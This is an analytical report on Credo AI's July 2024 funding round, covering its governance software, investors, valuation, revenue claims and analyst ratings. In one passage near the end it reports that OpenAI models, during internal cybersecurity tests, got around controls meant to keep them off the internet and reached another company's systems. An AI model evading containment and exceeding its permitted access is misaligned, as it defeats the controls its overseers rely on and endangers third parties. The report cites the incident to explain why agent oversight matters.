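# Credo AI's $21 million funding round of July 2024

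## Credo AI and its software before the 2024 round

On 30 July 2024 Credo AI, a four-year-old Californian software company, announced that it had raised $21 million. The new investors were CrimsoNox Capital of Singapore, Mozilla Ventures and FPV Ventures. Sands Capital, Decibel, Booz Allen Hamilton and AI Fund, which already held shares, also invested. The deal valued the company at $101 million, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Governance Startup Credo AI Gets $101 Million Valuation* (2024).

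Credo AI sells an AI governance platform. AI governance here means the policies, records and checks by which an organisation decides which AI systems it uses and answers for their effects. The platform is software that keeps all of this in one place: a list of the organisation's AI systems, an assessment of their risks, the policies that apply to them and the evidence of compliance. The humbler alternative is a spreadsheet. One reinsurance company ran its compliance checks in Excel before it bought Credo AI's product, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and its developers found the reports a heavy burden. (The OECD is an intergovernmental body that advises its mostly rich member states on economic policy.)

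### A hiring tool in the software

A hypothetical bank wants an AI tool to rank job applicants. The steps in this example are based on published descriptions of Credo AI's software up to mid-2024, most of them from the company.

The bank's staff first register the tool, entering its purpose and the people responsible for it, and then work out which rules apply. Credo AI rewrites laws, standards and companies' internal policies as sets of requirements, which it calls Policy Packs. A bank that hires in New York City needs the pack for Local Law 144, which requires employers to get an independent bias audit of such tools every year and publish it. If the bank also hires in Europe, it needs the pack for the EU AI Act, which classes hiring tools as high-risk, the category with the heaviest compliance duties.

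The next step is the risk assessment. The obvious risk for a hiring tool is bias, which can be measured in more than one way. In *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh* (2022), the company's chief executive described two measures to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Parity of outcomes compares how often the tool favours each group. If it recommends 30 of every 100 white men who apply and 18 of every 100 Black women, the women's rate is 0.6 of the men's. Parity of performance compares how often the tool is right for each group. If it wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified men and 25 percent of qualified women, it works worse for women, whatever the overall recommendation rates. A tool can pass one test and fail the other. Singh said that no single definition of fairness fits every use, and that Credo AI's staff agree on the measures with each customer. Customers can run the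 tests with Credo AI Lens, a free, open-source set of assessment tools that the company released in April 2022.

If the gap is too wide, the bank needs controls, which are measures that reduce a risk. For instance, a recruiter might have to look at every rejection, or the supplier might have to retrain the model. SiliconANGLE's *Credo AI raises $21M to help enterprises deploy AI safely and responsibly* describes how the software suggests controls. The bank's own staff have to put them in place.

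Then the bank's developers send in evidence, such as test results, to show that the tool meets each requirement. Compliance officers, lawyers and the personnel department can look at the same file and decide whether the tool may be used. The platform records the decisions behind the tool's creation, testing, deployment and monitoring, according to the company's launch release, which AIwire carried as *Credo AI Emerges from Stealth to Help Organizations Build Ethical AI* (2021). The bank then generates a report from a template for its own reviewers, an outside auditor, a regulator or a customer. The bank repeats this process. Singh advised the House to keep evaluating a system for as long as it is in use.

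A startup that matches workers to jobs used the Local Law 144 pack and met the law's requirements within two months, according to the OECD's *Credo AI Policy Packs* (2024). The details match AdeptID, the customer in Credo AI's *Beyond Compliance*, which also says the company's method was three times faster and cheaper than hiring consultants. Neither account is independent evidence. The OECD states in its entry for the *Credo AI Responsible AI Governance Platform* that it does not vet or endorse the tools in its catalogue, and Credo AI both supplied the software and reviewed the startup's assessment report as a third party.

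The same case shows how much bias testing depends on the customer's data. Comparing groups requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. The startup relied on what people reported about themselves, and people skip such questions or answer them wrongly. Many companies have no such data and can only partly test for bias.

Credo AI's software does not train models or, by itself, make them safe. If a bank enters a control for its hiring tool and then ignores it, the tool still ranks applicants as before. The quality of the evidence also depends on the people who submit it. Credo AI explains in its technical documentation that a team can run its own assessments without Lens, in which case the Policy Pack guides the work but no code connects its requirements to the tests.

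Ian Eisenberg, the head of Credo AI's governance research team, wrote in *Credo AI is hiring for AI Gov Researcher and more* that the company's main customers are businesses that use AI or build applications on top of it, rather than the laboratories that build the most powerful models. He argued that careful buyers push the developers who supply their models to build safer and more transparent systems. That is plausible, though he gave no example.

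### Founding and early money

Singh founded Credo AI in March 2020 with Eli Chen, an engineering leader who had worked at Netflix and Twitter. Singh had spent nearly two decades working on products at the chipmaker Qualcomm and at Microsoft. The company came into public view in October 2021, when it announced $5.5 million from Decibel, AI Fund and Village Global. AI Business reported in *Credo AI raises $5.5m to build ethical AI governance platform* that Decibel's founder, Jon Sakoda, joined the board.

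This was the seed round, the customary name for the first substantial money that a startup takes from professional investors, usually to build a product. A Series A normally follows once there is a product and some customers, and a Series B pays for expansion after that. The labels have no legal definition, and companies choose them freely. (In its July 2024 statements Credo AI wrote only of "new capital", without a letter.)

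Credo AI's launch release presented the product as the world's first comprehensive governance platform for AI. Axios was more reserved in *A startup wants to build ethical AI from the ground up* (2021), noting that it is difficult to define good behaviour for an AI system. The product became generally available only in April 2022, after the launch, according to Singh (2022) in *Credo AI Announces $12.8M Series A Funding Round for Responsible AI*.

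The Series A closed a month later, on 17 May 2022. Sands Capital led it, and Decibel and AI Fund invested again. Credo AI (2022) named Mastercard and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman as its leading customers. The company planned to spend the $12.8 million on product development, sales and its policy staff, who follow new AI rules and standards. Singh wanted Credo AI to go beyond record-keeping and become "The Seal of Good AI", and wrote of certifying both systems and people.

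On 3 May 2023 Booz Allen Hamilton (2023), a consulting firm that describes itself as the largest provider of AI services to the US federal government, announced that its venture arm had bought a stake in Credo AI. Booz Allen planned to use Policy Packs to help federal clients meet the growing number of government rules on AI. By July 2024 Credo AI was listing Booz Allen as a customer, but because the firm was also an investor and a sales channel, its business is weaker evidence of outside demand than Mastercard's. Credo AI had only 27 employees when Booz Allen invested, according to Defense Daily's *Booz Allen’s Venture Arm Invests In Company Focused On Ethical AI*.

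Booz Allen and Credo AI did not disclose the size of the stake, as Washington Technology noted in *Booz Allen invests in 'responsible' AI company* (2023). The seed round, the Series A and the 2024 money add up to $39.3 million, but Credo AI gave its total funding in July 2024 as $41.3 million. Booz Allen's investment could account for the $2 million difference. The data company Clay, in *How Much Did Credo AI Raise?*, lists the Series A at $14.8 million, $2 million more than announced, which would fit if someone had added the Booz Allen money to that round. This is a guess, and Clay is not a strong source.

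### Advising on rules and selling compliance

In 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce named Singh one of the first 27 members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president. She was still a member in 2024, according to the committee's *Year Two Insights Report* (2024). She also belongs to the OECD's network of AI experts, as its profile of her states.

Navrina Singh was probably an advisor to the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI, not a member. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that she served on the body, but the UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) does not list her. A University of Southern California biography, USC Marshall's *Navrina Singh*, describes her as an "advisor" to it.

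Singh advised governments on AI rules while her company sold software for complying with them, and she asked for rules that would create demand for it. In her 2022 House testimony, she urged policymakers to make companies disclose how they buy, build and use AI. She made a similar request to a Senate forum in November 2023. In the *Written Statement of Navrina Singh* (2023), she wrote that Congress should mandate reports on how companies govern their AI and what share of investment they devote to safety and governance. A few lines later, she offered Credo AI's own AI Trust Reports as one way to provide this transparency.

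She did this openly, as the company's chief executive, and none of it shows that she steered any committee's advice to benefit the company. The US committee could only advise, and its members were unpaid. Its founding charter, the *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* from NIST (the federal standards agency that supports the committee), provided for members from companies. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Nvidia all had people on the committee. These companies had a far larger commercial interest in AI rules than Credo AI did, but most of them would bear the cost of new duties, whereas Credo AI could sell the means of meeting them.

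The committee had safeguards against conflicts of interest. Members with a conflict in a matter did not count towards the quorum for it. In the renewed charter of September 2024, NIST specified that members who sit as individual experts fall under federal conflict-of-interest law and must file a financial disclosure every year. Those filings are confidential, so outsiders cannot use them to check how the committee handled any particular case.

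Singh does not appear to have answered the conflict-of-interest question in public. The nearest thing to a reply is a page advertising Credo AI's policy work, where the company presents its access to policymakers as a selling point. It tells customers that its discussions with policymakers and standard setters feed its "Policy Intelligence", which feeds the Policy Packs. It also lists Singh's committee seat among its awards. Other staff also connect policymaking with the product. Credo AI's policy director, Evi Fuelle, sits in the OECD's expert group on AI risk and accountability, and her OECD profile describes her job as one that "translates policy learnings to inform product".

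In his recruitment post, Eisenberg argued that practical tools prove governance is compatible with innovation, which encourages policymakers to "demand more". He meant this as a public benefit, and it may well be one, but such demands also expand the market for a compliance company.

### The claim to have coined "AI governance"

In its statement on the 2024 round, *Accelerating Global Growth and Innovation in AI Governance*, Credo AI wrote that it had "coined the term AI governance", which is wrong. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, used the term in the title of *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, published in August 2018, about a year and a half before Credo AI existed. Dafoe used it more broadly, for the question of how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI, including its politics and its military side. A company's list of hiring tools is a small part of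 that question.

In its press release for the same round, Credo AI made the weaker claim of "pioneering" the AI governance category. This is easier to defend because the company was selling a dedicated product by 2021, though that doesn't show it was the first to do so. The company mostly described what it sold as "Responsible AI" in 2022, but by 2024 its main label was "AI governance". Singh distinguished the two in an interview for McKinsey's *Keeping artificial intelligence real*, describing responsible AI as an outcome that each organisation defines for itself and AI governance as the practice that leads to it. The company also claims to have coined "Policy Pack" in its present sense, and there is little reason to doubt this because the term names part of its own software.

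## The July 2024 round in the company's statement, the press and databases

Credo AI announced the round in a press release and a blog post, and Bloomberg and SiliconANGLE covered it the same day. All four texts agree on the $21 million, the seven investors and the running total of $41.3 million. They differ on who led the round, and only Bloomberg gave a valuation.

The first investor listed is CrimsoNox, not "CrimsonX". Credo AI used the spelling "CrimsoNox" in its release, as did Pear Therapeutics (2020), a maker of software-based medical treatments, when it announced its own funding round. The registered name is Crimsonox Capital Private Limited, according to EMIS's *Crimsonox Capital Private Limited (Singapore)*.

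Credo AI announced the round on 30 July 2024, but the deal may have closed earlier. The data company Clay and StartupIntros' *Series B funding round for Credo AI raising $21M in July 2024* both date it to 1 July, which is probably a placeholder for the month. StartupIntros also dates the Series A to 1 May 2022, though Credo AI announced it on 17 May.

### The lead investor and the series label

A lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms of a round and often puts in the most money. Bloomberg reported that CrimsoNox led this one, while SiliconANGLE wrote that all three new investors did. Credo AI named no lead. It said in its release that the money came "from" the three new investors "with participation from" the four existing ones. Startups often name their lead investors before "with participation from", so SiliconANGLE may have inferred that all three led the round.

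CrimsoNox probably led the round. Bloomberg is the better source on this point because it clearly had information of its own. It had the story before the announcement, quoted both Singh and an existing investor, and reported a valuation that is missing from the release. Credo AI also listed CrimsoNox first, and its blog post quoted only one investor, CrimsoNox's chief executive. Mozilla Ventures put its own name first in a summary on its website but didn't claim to have led.

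The databases do not show clearly whether CrimsoNox led the round. StartupIntros marks Mozilla Ventures and FPV as leads, but not CrimsoNox. Fundable's *CrimsoNox Capital* counts three investments by the firm, none as lead, while PipeSeed's *Crimsonox Capital* counts about three and credits the firm with leading one.

The databases also disagree about the round's label. Clay and StartupIntros call it a Series B, and Raising.fi's *Credo AI* calls it a Series A. Founder Lodge (2024) gives the type as "Unknown", which is the most accurate. "Series B" is a natural guess for the round after a Series A, and the investors' contracts may well use it, but neither Credo AI nor Bloomberg did. A site can also introduce the label when summarising another site's story. The security news service Cyware described SiliconANGLE's story as a report of a "Series B funding round", a term SiliconANGLE had not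 used.

Some databases omit the round. GetLatka's *Credo AI revenue & funding*, updated in October 2026, still lists the 2022 Series A as the company's latest round.

| Source | Lead investor | Label | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credo AI | None named | None | $41.3 million |
| Bloomberg | CrimsoNox | None | $41.3 million |
| SiliconANGLE | CrimsoNox, Mozilla Ventures, FPV | None | $41.3 million |
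| Clay | CrimsoNox, Mozilla Ventures, FPV | Series B | $41.3 million |
| StartupIntros | Mozilla Ventures, FPV | Series B | $42 million |
| Raising.fi | CrimsoNox, Mozilla Ventures, FPV | Series A | $33.8 million |
| GetLatka | Round missing | Round missing | $18.3 million |

### The missing $2 million

The lower totals in the table each leave out one round. GetLatka and Seedtable both give $18.3 million, the sum of the seed round and the Series A. Raising.fi left out the seed round and added the other two.

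Credo AI's own total is $2 million more than the sum of its announced rounds. Booz Allen's 2023 investment, of an undisclosed amount, could account for the difference. Clay's figure for the Series A is too high by about the same amount, and StartupIntros' *Series A funding round for Credo AI raising $15M in May 2022* gives the same figure, rounded up. StartupIntros also counts four investors in that round, but Credo AI (2022) named only three. The fourth could be Booz Allen, if someone recorded its later investment under the Series A.

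This remains an inference. AI Fund might have put in money before the seed round, for instance. Mozilla was already calling Credo AI "an AI Fund company" in June 2020, more than a year before the company announced any funding. But that would not explain why two databases count the extra money in the Series A, so Booz Allen is the better guess.

### What a valuation of $101 million means

Bloomberg reported a valuation of $101 million, about double that of 2022. It gave no source and did not say whether the figure was pre-money (the company's agreed value before the new money goes in) or post-money (its value afterwards).

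If the $101 million valuation is post-money, Credo AI was worth $80 million before the deal, and the round bought 21/101, or about 20.8 percent, of the company. If it is pre-money, Credo AI was worth $122 million afterwards, and the round bought 21/122, or about 17.2 percent. Someone who owned 10 percent before the round and bought no more shares would have owned 7.9 percent afterwards in the first case and 8.3 percent in the second. Both calculations assume that all the money went to Credo AI for new shares, as the company's phrase "new capital" suggests, and none went to existing shareholders for theirs.

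Whether the $101 million is pre-money or post-money also affects how much the company's value grew. Clay gives the 2022 valuation as about $50.5 million, exactly half of $101 million, so someone probably calculated it from Bloomberg's "about double". If both figures are post-money, $21 million of the roughly $50 million increase was cash from the new round. Before that cash, the company's value had risen from about $50 million to $80 million in 26 months, or roughly 60 percent. It doubled only if the $101 million is pre-money. Press reports more often give the post-money figure, so the smaller rise and the larger stake for investors are somewhat more likely.

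Even then, $101 million is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the number of all shares, not what all of Credo AI's shares would have sold for. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and staff receive anything from a sale, so ordinary shares are worth less. Credo AI has not published the terms of the shares it sold in 2024.

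If CrimsoNox negotiated the price, that counts in the valuation's favour, because CrimsoNox had no earlier stake in the company. Existing shareholders who set the price of a new round have a reason to keep it high, because it also sets the value of the shares they already own.

### The new investors

CrimsoNox is the least known of the seven. Its chief executive, Gan Yong Aik (Yong Aik Gan in Credo AI's release), co-founded it in 2015 after 17 years at Goldman Sachs, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Gan Yong Aik*.

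Bloomberg called CrimsoNox a venture capital firm, but it is probably a single-family office, a firm that invests one family's wealth. Altss' *CrimsoNox Capital Overview* and Fundable both describe it that way. So does the Milken Institute's biography of Gerald Goh, who used to run the firm's alternative investments. The biography is a better source because people usually supply such biographies themselves. Fundable adds that the family is a prominent one from Southeast Asia, but doesn't name it. A family office can buy shares in startups just as a venture fund does, so the two descriptions can overlap. However, a venture fund invests for many outside parties and normally has to pay them back within about ten years, while a family office can wait longer and has fewer people to answer to if the investment fails.

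CrimsoNox has little public record in software. Fundable lists only two other investments by the firm, Pear Therapeutics and IVX Health, both in health care. Gan gave a moral reason for backing Credo AI, saying that as AI advances, people's commitment to safety and ethics has to keep pace with their enthusiasm for progress. He did not mention the product, customers or market size.

Mohamed Nanabhay, managing partner of Mozilla Ventures, the venture arm of the organisation behind the Firefox browser, praised Credo AI's software in the release for letting companies build in compliance and safety measures at every stage of an AI product's life. The fund does not seem to have published a separate case for the deal, and its page on the deal only links to Bloomberg's article. In *Backing bold ideas*, Nanabhay wrote more generally that the fund, unlike most Silicon Valley funds, wants to balance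 social impact with business growth, and that trustworthy AI is one of its three priorities. He named Credo AI as a leader in AI governance, alongside Fiddler AI and Holistic AI.

Mozilla Ventures owns shares in all three. Holistic AI also sells an AI governance platform, so the fund was backing the whole category, and its investment is weaker evidence that Credo AI would beat its rivals. By 2026 the fund's argument had shifted to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Mozilla Ventures' *At the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) presents Credo AI as a builder of the continuous monitoring that such systems need. This later argument is weak evidence of why the fund bought the shares in 2024, though it may be a good reason to hold them now.

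Mozilla also had an earlier connection to Singh, who joined the board of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit that owns the Firefox business, in June 2020. A CV on the website Stackforce, which is not a strong source, gives May 2023 as the date she left. If that is right, she left more than a year before the funding announcement. But she was on the board when Mozilla set up its venture fund in 2022, and Credo AI did not mention the connection in its release.

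The third newcomer, FPV Ventures, is a $450 million fund for young companies, according to HumanX, a conference organiser. Its co-founder Pegah Ebrahimi had been chief operating officer of Cisco's collaboration business and of technology investment banking at Morgan Stanley. She argued in Credo AI's release that customers, boards and executives must trust an AI system before a company can use it for anything important. FPV does not appear to have published a fuller account.

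### The returning investors

Sands Capital is by far the largest of the investment firms. It is an employee-owned firm founded in 1992 and managed more than $58 billion for clients in June 2025, according to MTEC's *Sands Capital Ventures*. The entire $21 million round would have been less than 0.05% of that amount.

Scott Frederick of Sands gave somewhat different reasons for investing in 2022 and 2024. When his firm led the Series A, he warned that AI could do irreparable damage to society without proper governance, and he praised Credo AI for bringing a customer's technical and business staff together. Two years later he told Bloomberg that companies faced too many rules to follow on their own. In the 2024 release he also cited Credo AI's work with "numerous organizations". He discussed the investment again in a Sands Capital podcast, *Credo AI*, released in March 2025. The programme notes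 list a segment on "Market Timing and Other Potential Headwinds", so Sands was willing to discuss the possibility that demand would develop late.

Decibel invests in young companies that work on AI and cybersecurity. Its founding partner, Jon Sakoda, was an early investor in the internet company Cloudflare, according to Black Hat's *Jon Sakoda*. Decibel's *Credo AI*, which announced the firm's first investment in the company in 2021, says Decibel backed it because of the unintended consequences of badly designed AI. In 2024 Sakoda made the more commercial argument that companies of every kind need compliance and governance for their AI projects to last.

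Neither Booz Allen nor AI Fund gave a reason for investing in the 2024 release. Booz Allen had given one the year before, saying that companies and agencies mostly handled responsible AI by hand and that this manual work could not keep up with the growth of AI. Its $100 million venture arm looks for commercial technology that Booz Allen's federal clients can use, including for military purposes, so Booz Allen had a use for Credo AI's software whether or not the shares gained value.

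AI Fund, founded by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, helps start companies and invests in them. AI Fund's *Credo AI* briefly describes the business but does not argue for the investment. Village Global, which took part in the seed round, is not among the investors Credo AI named for the 2024 round.

Four existing shareholders put in more money, which is mildly encouraging because they had seen more of the company's accounts than any newcomer, though they also had earlier investments to protect. The reasons investors gave in the release are all promotional, and none includes a sales figure, a forecast or a comparison with a competitor.

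### What the parties kept private

Credo AI has not said how much each investor put in, but a few facts about the funds allow a rough guess. Mozilla Ventures started in 2022 with $35 million, and Nanabhay later counted more than 45 investments, an average of less than $800,000 each if the fund had raised nothing more. NFX's directory entry *FPV Ventures* gives Ebrahimi's usual range as $100,000 to $5 million, with $1.5 million as the typical amount. If both funds made investments of their usual size, they put in a few million dollars between them, and most of the $21 million came from CrimsoNox and the returning investors, which fits Bloomberg's account of the lead. But either fund may have made an exception, and FPV is large enough to have invested much more.

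There is no public information on new board seats, though lead investors often ask for one. Sakoda joined the board after the seed round, but in July 2024 Credo AI announced three new executives and no new director.

A filing with the US securities regulator might fill some of the gaps. Companies that sell shares privately under Regulation D must file a notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The form gives the sale date, the amount sold and the names of directors and executives, but not the valuation. Ordinary web searches turn up no Form D from Credo AI. This does not show that the company broke a rule, because a private sale can also rely on an exemption that does not require the form. Innolope's *KredosAI, Inc* describes a $7 million filing from June 2026 by a similarly named but unrelated company in Washington state.

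The company's certificate of incorporation would be more useful for estimating the valuation, since it would normally give the number of shares the company may issue and the original price of its preferred shares. The share marketplace Forge uses such certificates to estimate post-money valuations, but its *Credo AI IPO*, last updated in July 2025, gave neither a valuation estimate nor a share price for Credo AI. It listed the World Economic Forum among the company's major investors, probably because the forum had once given Credo AI an award.

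## What the money was for, and how the company has grown

Credo AI said it would spend the $21 million on sales and marketing, content on new laws and standards, integrations with other software, expansion abroad, and staff. It did not say how much would go to each.

In its blog post, Credo AI named two priorities, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. It also said that its Policy Packs already matched the final text of the Act and that its software already had guidance on the ISO standard, so the new money could extend this work but did not start it.

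The integrations were meant to connect the platform to the tools engineers use to build, test and run AI models, and to the general compliance software that large companies already own. Without them, someone has to copy test results into the platform by hand.

Credo AI planned to expand in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and the Asia-Pacific region. It introduced three senior hires in the release: Mike Rogers as head of revenue, Jessica Amato as head of people and Benjamin Zamora as vice president of engineering. It was also recruiting in engineering, customer support, policy, product and marketing.

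These are normal plans for a software company of this size. They are also so broad that almost any later spending would fit them.

### Products and partnerships since the round

The integrations are the most clearly documented. On 28 April 2025 Credo AI announced an OEM agreement with IBM (Singh, 2025, *Credo AI and IBM Empowering Trustworthy AI through OEM Collaboration*). The agreement lets IBM sell Credo AI's Policy Packs under its own brand. Customers of watsonx.governance, IBM's AI governance platform, can buy them as an add-on called Compliance Accelerators.

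IBM is therefore both a competitor and a sales channel. The deal suggests that the Policy Packs are good, since IBM could have written its own. Credo AI presented the add-on as a way to introduce customers to its other products, but a company that gets the Policy Packs through IBM also has less reason to buy Credo AI's platform. The companies published no price or sales figures, so it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

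Three weeks later, on 19 May 2025, Credo AI launched an integration with Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications. A company's governance team decides which risks a system must be tested for, and the integration gives developers the code to run those tests, such as checks for bias or for whether a chatbot's answers match its source documents. The results go back to the Credo AI platform as evidence. For customers who build on Azure, this partly closes the earlier gap between the Policy Packs and a team's own tests. Credo AI described the integration as live but also as "in active pilots", so few customers were probably using it then.

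By July 2025 the company had a formal programme with more than 30 partners, including Microsoft, IBM, Databricks and McKinsey. Databricks and McKinsey were already partners when Credo AI announced the round.

The evidence of expansion abroad is thinner. In February 2026 Credo AI signed a memorandum of understanding with G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, to promote responsible AI in the "Global South". Singh said that the partnership lets organisations there deploy AI faster and govern it at scale. But G42 (2026) says only that the collaboration "will consider" designing governance frameworks, monitoring tools and training programmes, and mentions no money, product or deadline. Better evidence comes from Version 1, an Irish IT services company that uses the platform for its own projects and its clients'. Credo AI does not appear to have published sales or customer numbers by region.

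Credo AI's largest change since 2024 involves AI agents, which neither of its July 2024 statements about the round mentions. By December 2025, the analyst firm Intellyx was reporting that customers could use Credo AI's platform to keep track of their own agents, and that the platform itself used agents to do some of the governance work. GAIA, the company's assistant for doing such work, became generally available on 13 May 2026.

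Credo AI's *Measurable Trust for Every AI System* describes how the platform now handles a customer's agents. The customer registers each agent on a card that gives its purpose, tools, data sources and limits. The platform maps the dependencies between agents and passes policies down from one to the next. Once an agent is running, the software checks the record of its actions for policy violations and refers risky cases to a person. This goes well beyond the record-keeping of 2024. But Credo AI still lists some of the connections that would enforce its policies as "planned", including those to the gateways through which programs exchange data, so for now the platform seems better at detecting violations than at stopping them.

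On 22 September 2026 Credo AI added AIUC-1 to its platform. The Cloud Security Alliance describes AIUC-1 as a standard for assessing the security, safety and reliability of particular AI agent deployments against a set of controls. To explain why companies need it, Credo AI pointed to an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in August. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. The example doesn't fit Credo AI's business very well, since AI laboratories are not its main customers.

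It is unclear whether the 2024 round paid for any particular product, because Credo AI is a private company that does not publish accounts and it also had income from customers. The Microsoft integration may have been under way before the round, since the companies first announced it in November 2024, less than four months afterwards. Work on agents began to appear later, when the company could have been spending the new money, but most software companies were adding agents by then.

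### Revenue and headcount

In the July 2024 release, Credo AI said it had "tripled its revenue this year" and grown its team threefold. It did not give a revenue figure, say when the staff growth began, or explain how revenue could triple when the year was only seven months old.

The best available figures come from GetLatka, a weak source that does not list the 2024 round. The table also includes one count from Defense Daily, a trade newspaper.

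| Date | Employees | Annual revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 12 | No figure | GetLatka |
| May 2022 | 14 | $1.7 million | GetLatka |
| December 2022 | 21 | No figure | GetLatka |
| May 2023 | 27 | No figure | Defense Daily |
| December 2023 | 36 | $3.2 million (estimate) | GetLatka |
| October 2024 | 52 | $3.7 million (estimate) | GetLatka |

The headcounts are more reliable than the revenue figures. GetLatka took most of the headcounts from LinkedIn, where they depend on what people enter in their profiles. But Defense Daily reported 27 employees in May 2023, which is about what steady growth from 21 in December 2022 to 36 a year later would give.

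On the same assumption of steady growth, Credo AI had about 47 employees when it announced the round. That is 3.4 times as many as in May 2022, when its previous round, the Series A, closed, but only 1.7 times as many as in May 2023 and 1.3 times as many as in December 2023. The claim that the team had tripled is probably true if the company was counting from the Series A. A reader of the release might take it to mean growth in 2024 alone, and for that period it is almost certainly false.

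Credo AI's claim that its revenue tripled is harder to judge. GetLatka's estimates rise by only 16 percent between December 2023 and October 2024. If revenue had tripled to $3.7 million, it would have started at about $1.2 million, which is less than GetLatka's estimate for May 2022. The claim and the estimates therefore can't both be right, unless Credo AI was measuring something narrower, such as newly signed contracts. GetLatka doesn't explain its estimates and has no recorded source for the 2022 figure, so they are too weak to refute the claim.

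A valuation of $101 million was about 27 times revenue if annual revenue was $3.7 million, but between 10 and 11 times if revenue had tripled from $3.2 million to $9.6 million. An investor paying the higher multiple needs much faster growth to make a profit. The investors had presumably seen the actual revenue figure, but outsiders can't check it.

Credo AI does not seem to have given a revenue figure since. In September 2026, its *About us* page had no figures for revenue, headcount or customers.

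### Customers

Credo AI named four customers in July 2024: Mastercard, Northrop Grumman, Booz Allen Hamilton and Ruffalo Noel Levitz. The list is weak evidence of recent growth, because the company had already named Mastercard and Northrop Grumman as customers in 2022, and Booz Allen was a shareholder. The only other customer named was Ruffalo Noel Levitz, a consulting firm that helps American universities recruit students and raise money. Singh also wrote of "many more" customers among the world's 2,000 largest public companies but gave no number.

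Later lists are a little better. Credo AI named Cisco alongside Mastercard in the IBM announcement of April 2025. By mid-2026 its home page, *The Trust Layer for Enterprise AI*, carried testimonials from Mastercard, the financial company Principal and Version 1, among others. Andrew Reiskind, Mastercard's chief data officer, said the registries of AI systems and suppliers helped Mastercard keep control of all its uses of AI. Companies choose their own testimonials, but Mastercard was a customer by 2022 and still praised the product publicly four years later, which suggests that it found the software useful.

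Partnerships make the customer base harder to count. Many of the partners in the 2025 programme are also customers, according to TechIntelPro's *Credo AI Launches Global Partner Program for Trusted AI Governance*. As with Booz Allen, a partner's subscription is weaker evidence of outside demand.

### The Forrester and Gartner ratings

Two research firms that advise companies on buying software have rated Credo AI since the round, with quite different results.

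Forrester named Credo AI a Leader in its Q3 2025 Wave report on AI governance. The report covered ten vendors, and only Credo AI and IBM were Leaders, according to Spotlight's *Top Vendor Products for AI Governance Solutions in 2025*. Forrester analyst Michele Goetz wrote that Credo AI had the "highest adoption rate by large global enterprises across all industries". This is the strongest outside evidence that the company has many large customers, though the passage Credo AI quotes contains no number.

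Forrester scored each vendor on 19 criteria, and Credo AI received the top score of 5 on 12 of them. They include the catalogue of AI systems, policy management, compliance audits, testing workflows, ease of use, vision, innovation, partners and adoption. Credo AI has publicised only its top scores. A competitor, Collibra, published the full list of criteria, which makes it possible to work out the other seven:

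- the operation of AI models (ModelOps)
- observability, meaning how well the software shows what a running AI system is doing
- monitoring of how much people use AI
- integration and interoperability
- data governance
- product roadmap
- pricing flexibility and transparency

Credo AI may have scored a respectable 3 or 4 on these, but in mid-2025 the product was strongest at keeping records and applying policies, and less strong at monitoring AI systems while they ran. Integration, one of the stated uses of the 2024 money, also did not get a top score. Timing may partly explain this. Forrester ignored features released after 14 May 2025, according to Spotlight's *How does Forrester define the AI Governance Solutions market in 2025?*, and Credo AI launched its Azure integration five days later.

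The company's product page pairs the figure "100%" with the words "Forrester Perfect Scores", although it received 12 perfect scores out of a possible 19, or 63 percent. The page also gives the correct number, 12.

Gartner rated Credo AI less favourably in its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, which it published on 16 June 2026 and which covered 13 vendors. A Magic Quadrant is a chart that plots vendors by completeness of vision and ability to execute. Vendors that are strong on both are Leaders. Credo AI reported in *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant* that it was a Visionary, which means that it did well on vision but less well on execution.

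Gartner's *FAQ* on its method describes Visionaries as vendors whose "ability to deliver against that vision is less proven", and adds that this position is typical in growing markets. In a shorter explanation on another page, Gartner says more bluntly that Visionaries "do not yet execute well". Execution covers the product as well as the vendor's viability, sales, pricing, marketing, customer experience and operations, so a small company can score lower than IBM on execution for reasons that have little to do with its software.

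Credo AI also seems to have placed low among the Visionaries. OneTrust, a competitor in the same group, says on its website that the chart shows IBM, Truyo and ServiceNow as Leaders, and OneTrust, Airia and ModelOp in the upper part of the Visionaries' quadrant, above Credo AI and Monitaur. OneTrust has an interest in the comparison, but anyone with the chart could check its description.

Gartner published a companion report a day later, *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), which rates the products themselves on 13 capabilities. Holistic AI says it received the highest score for risk and compliance, 3.90 out of 5. Risk and compliance is the core of Credo AI's business, so this result is more awkward for the company than the position on the chart. Gartner also found, in a passage Holistic AI quotes, that few products meet all the needs of the people who run AI governance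 in large companies.

Forrester and Gartner used different criteria and compared different sets of vendors, so their reports don't show that Credo AI declined between the two. One important disagreement is that Forrester gave Credo AI its top score for adoption, while Gartner placed it below most of the other Visionaries on a measure that includes sales and customer experience.

### Whether the software reduces harm

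These ratings help a company choose between products, but they do not measure whether the bank in the earlier example rejects fewer qualified applicants after it buys the software. Forrester's criteria include testing workflows and compliance audits, and Gartner's include evidence collection and risk scoring, but neither firm counts the mistakes that the tracked AI systems make.

Credo AI's own figures are mostly about speed. The company advertises "10x Faster Compliance" and "60% Faster Reviews" on its home page, and both figures match customer testimonials. Brian DeAngelis, the chief data scientist at AdeptID, said the platform made complying with the EU AI Act at least ten times faster than doing it by hand. An unnamed head of AI risk at a biotech company said review times had dropped by 60 percent. On its product page, Credo AI also applies the tenfold figure to ISO standards and NIST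 guidance. If DeAngelis's testimonial is the only basis for that figure, the company has turned one startup's estimate about one law into a general claim.

Faster compliance could reduce harm indirectly, since a team that spends less time on paperwork can spend more on fixing problems. It could also just let a company release more AI systems in the same time. Credo AI sells the software partly as a way to adopt AI faster.

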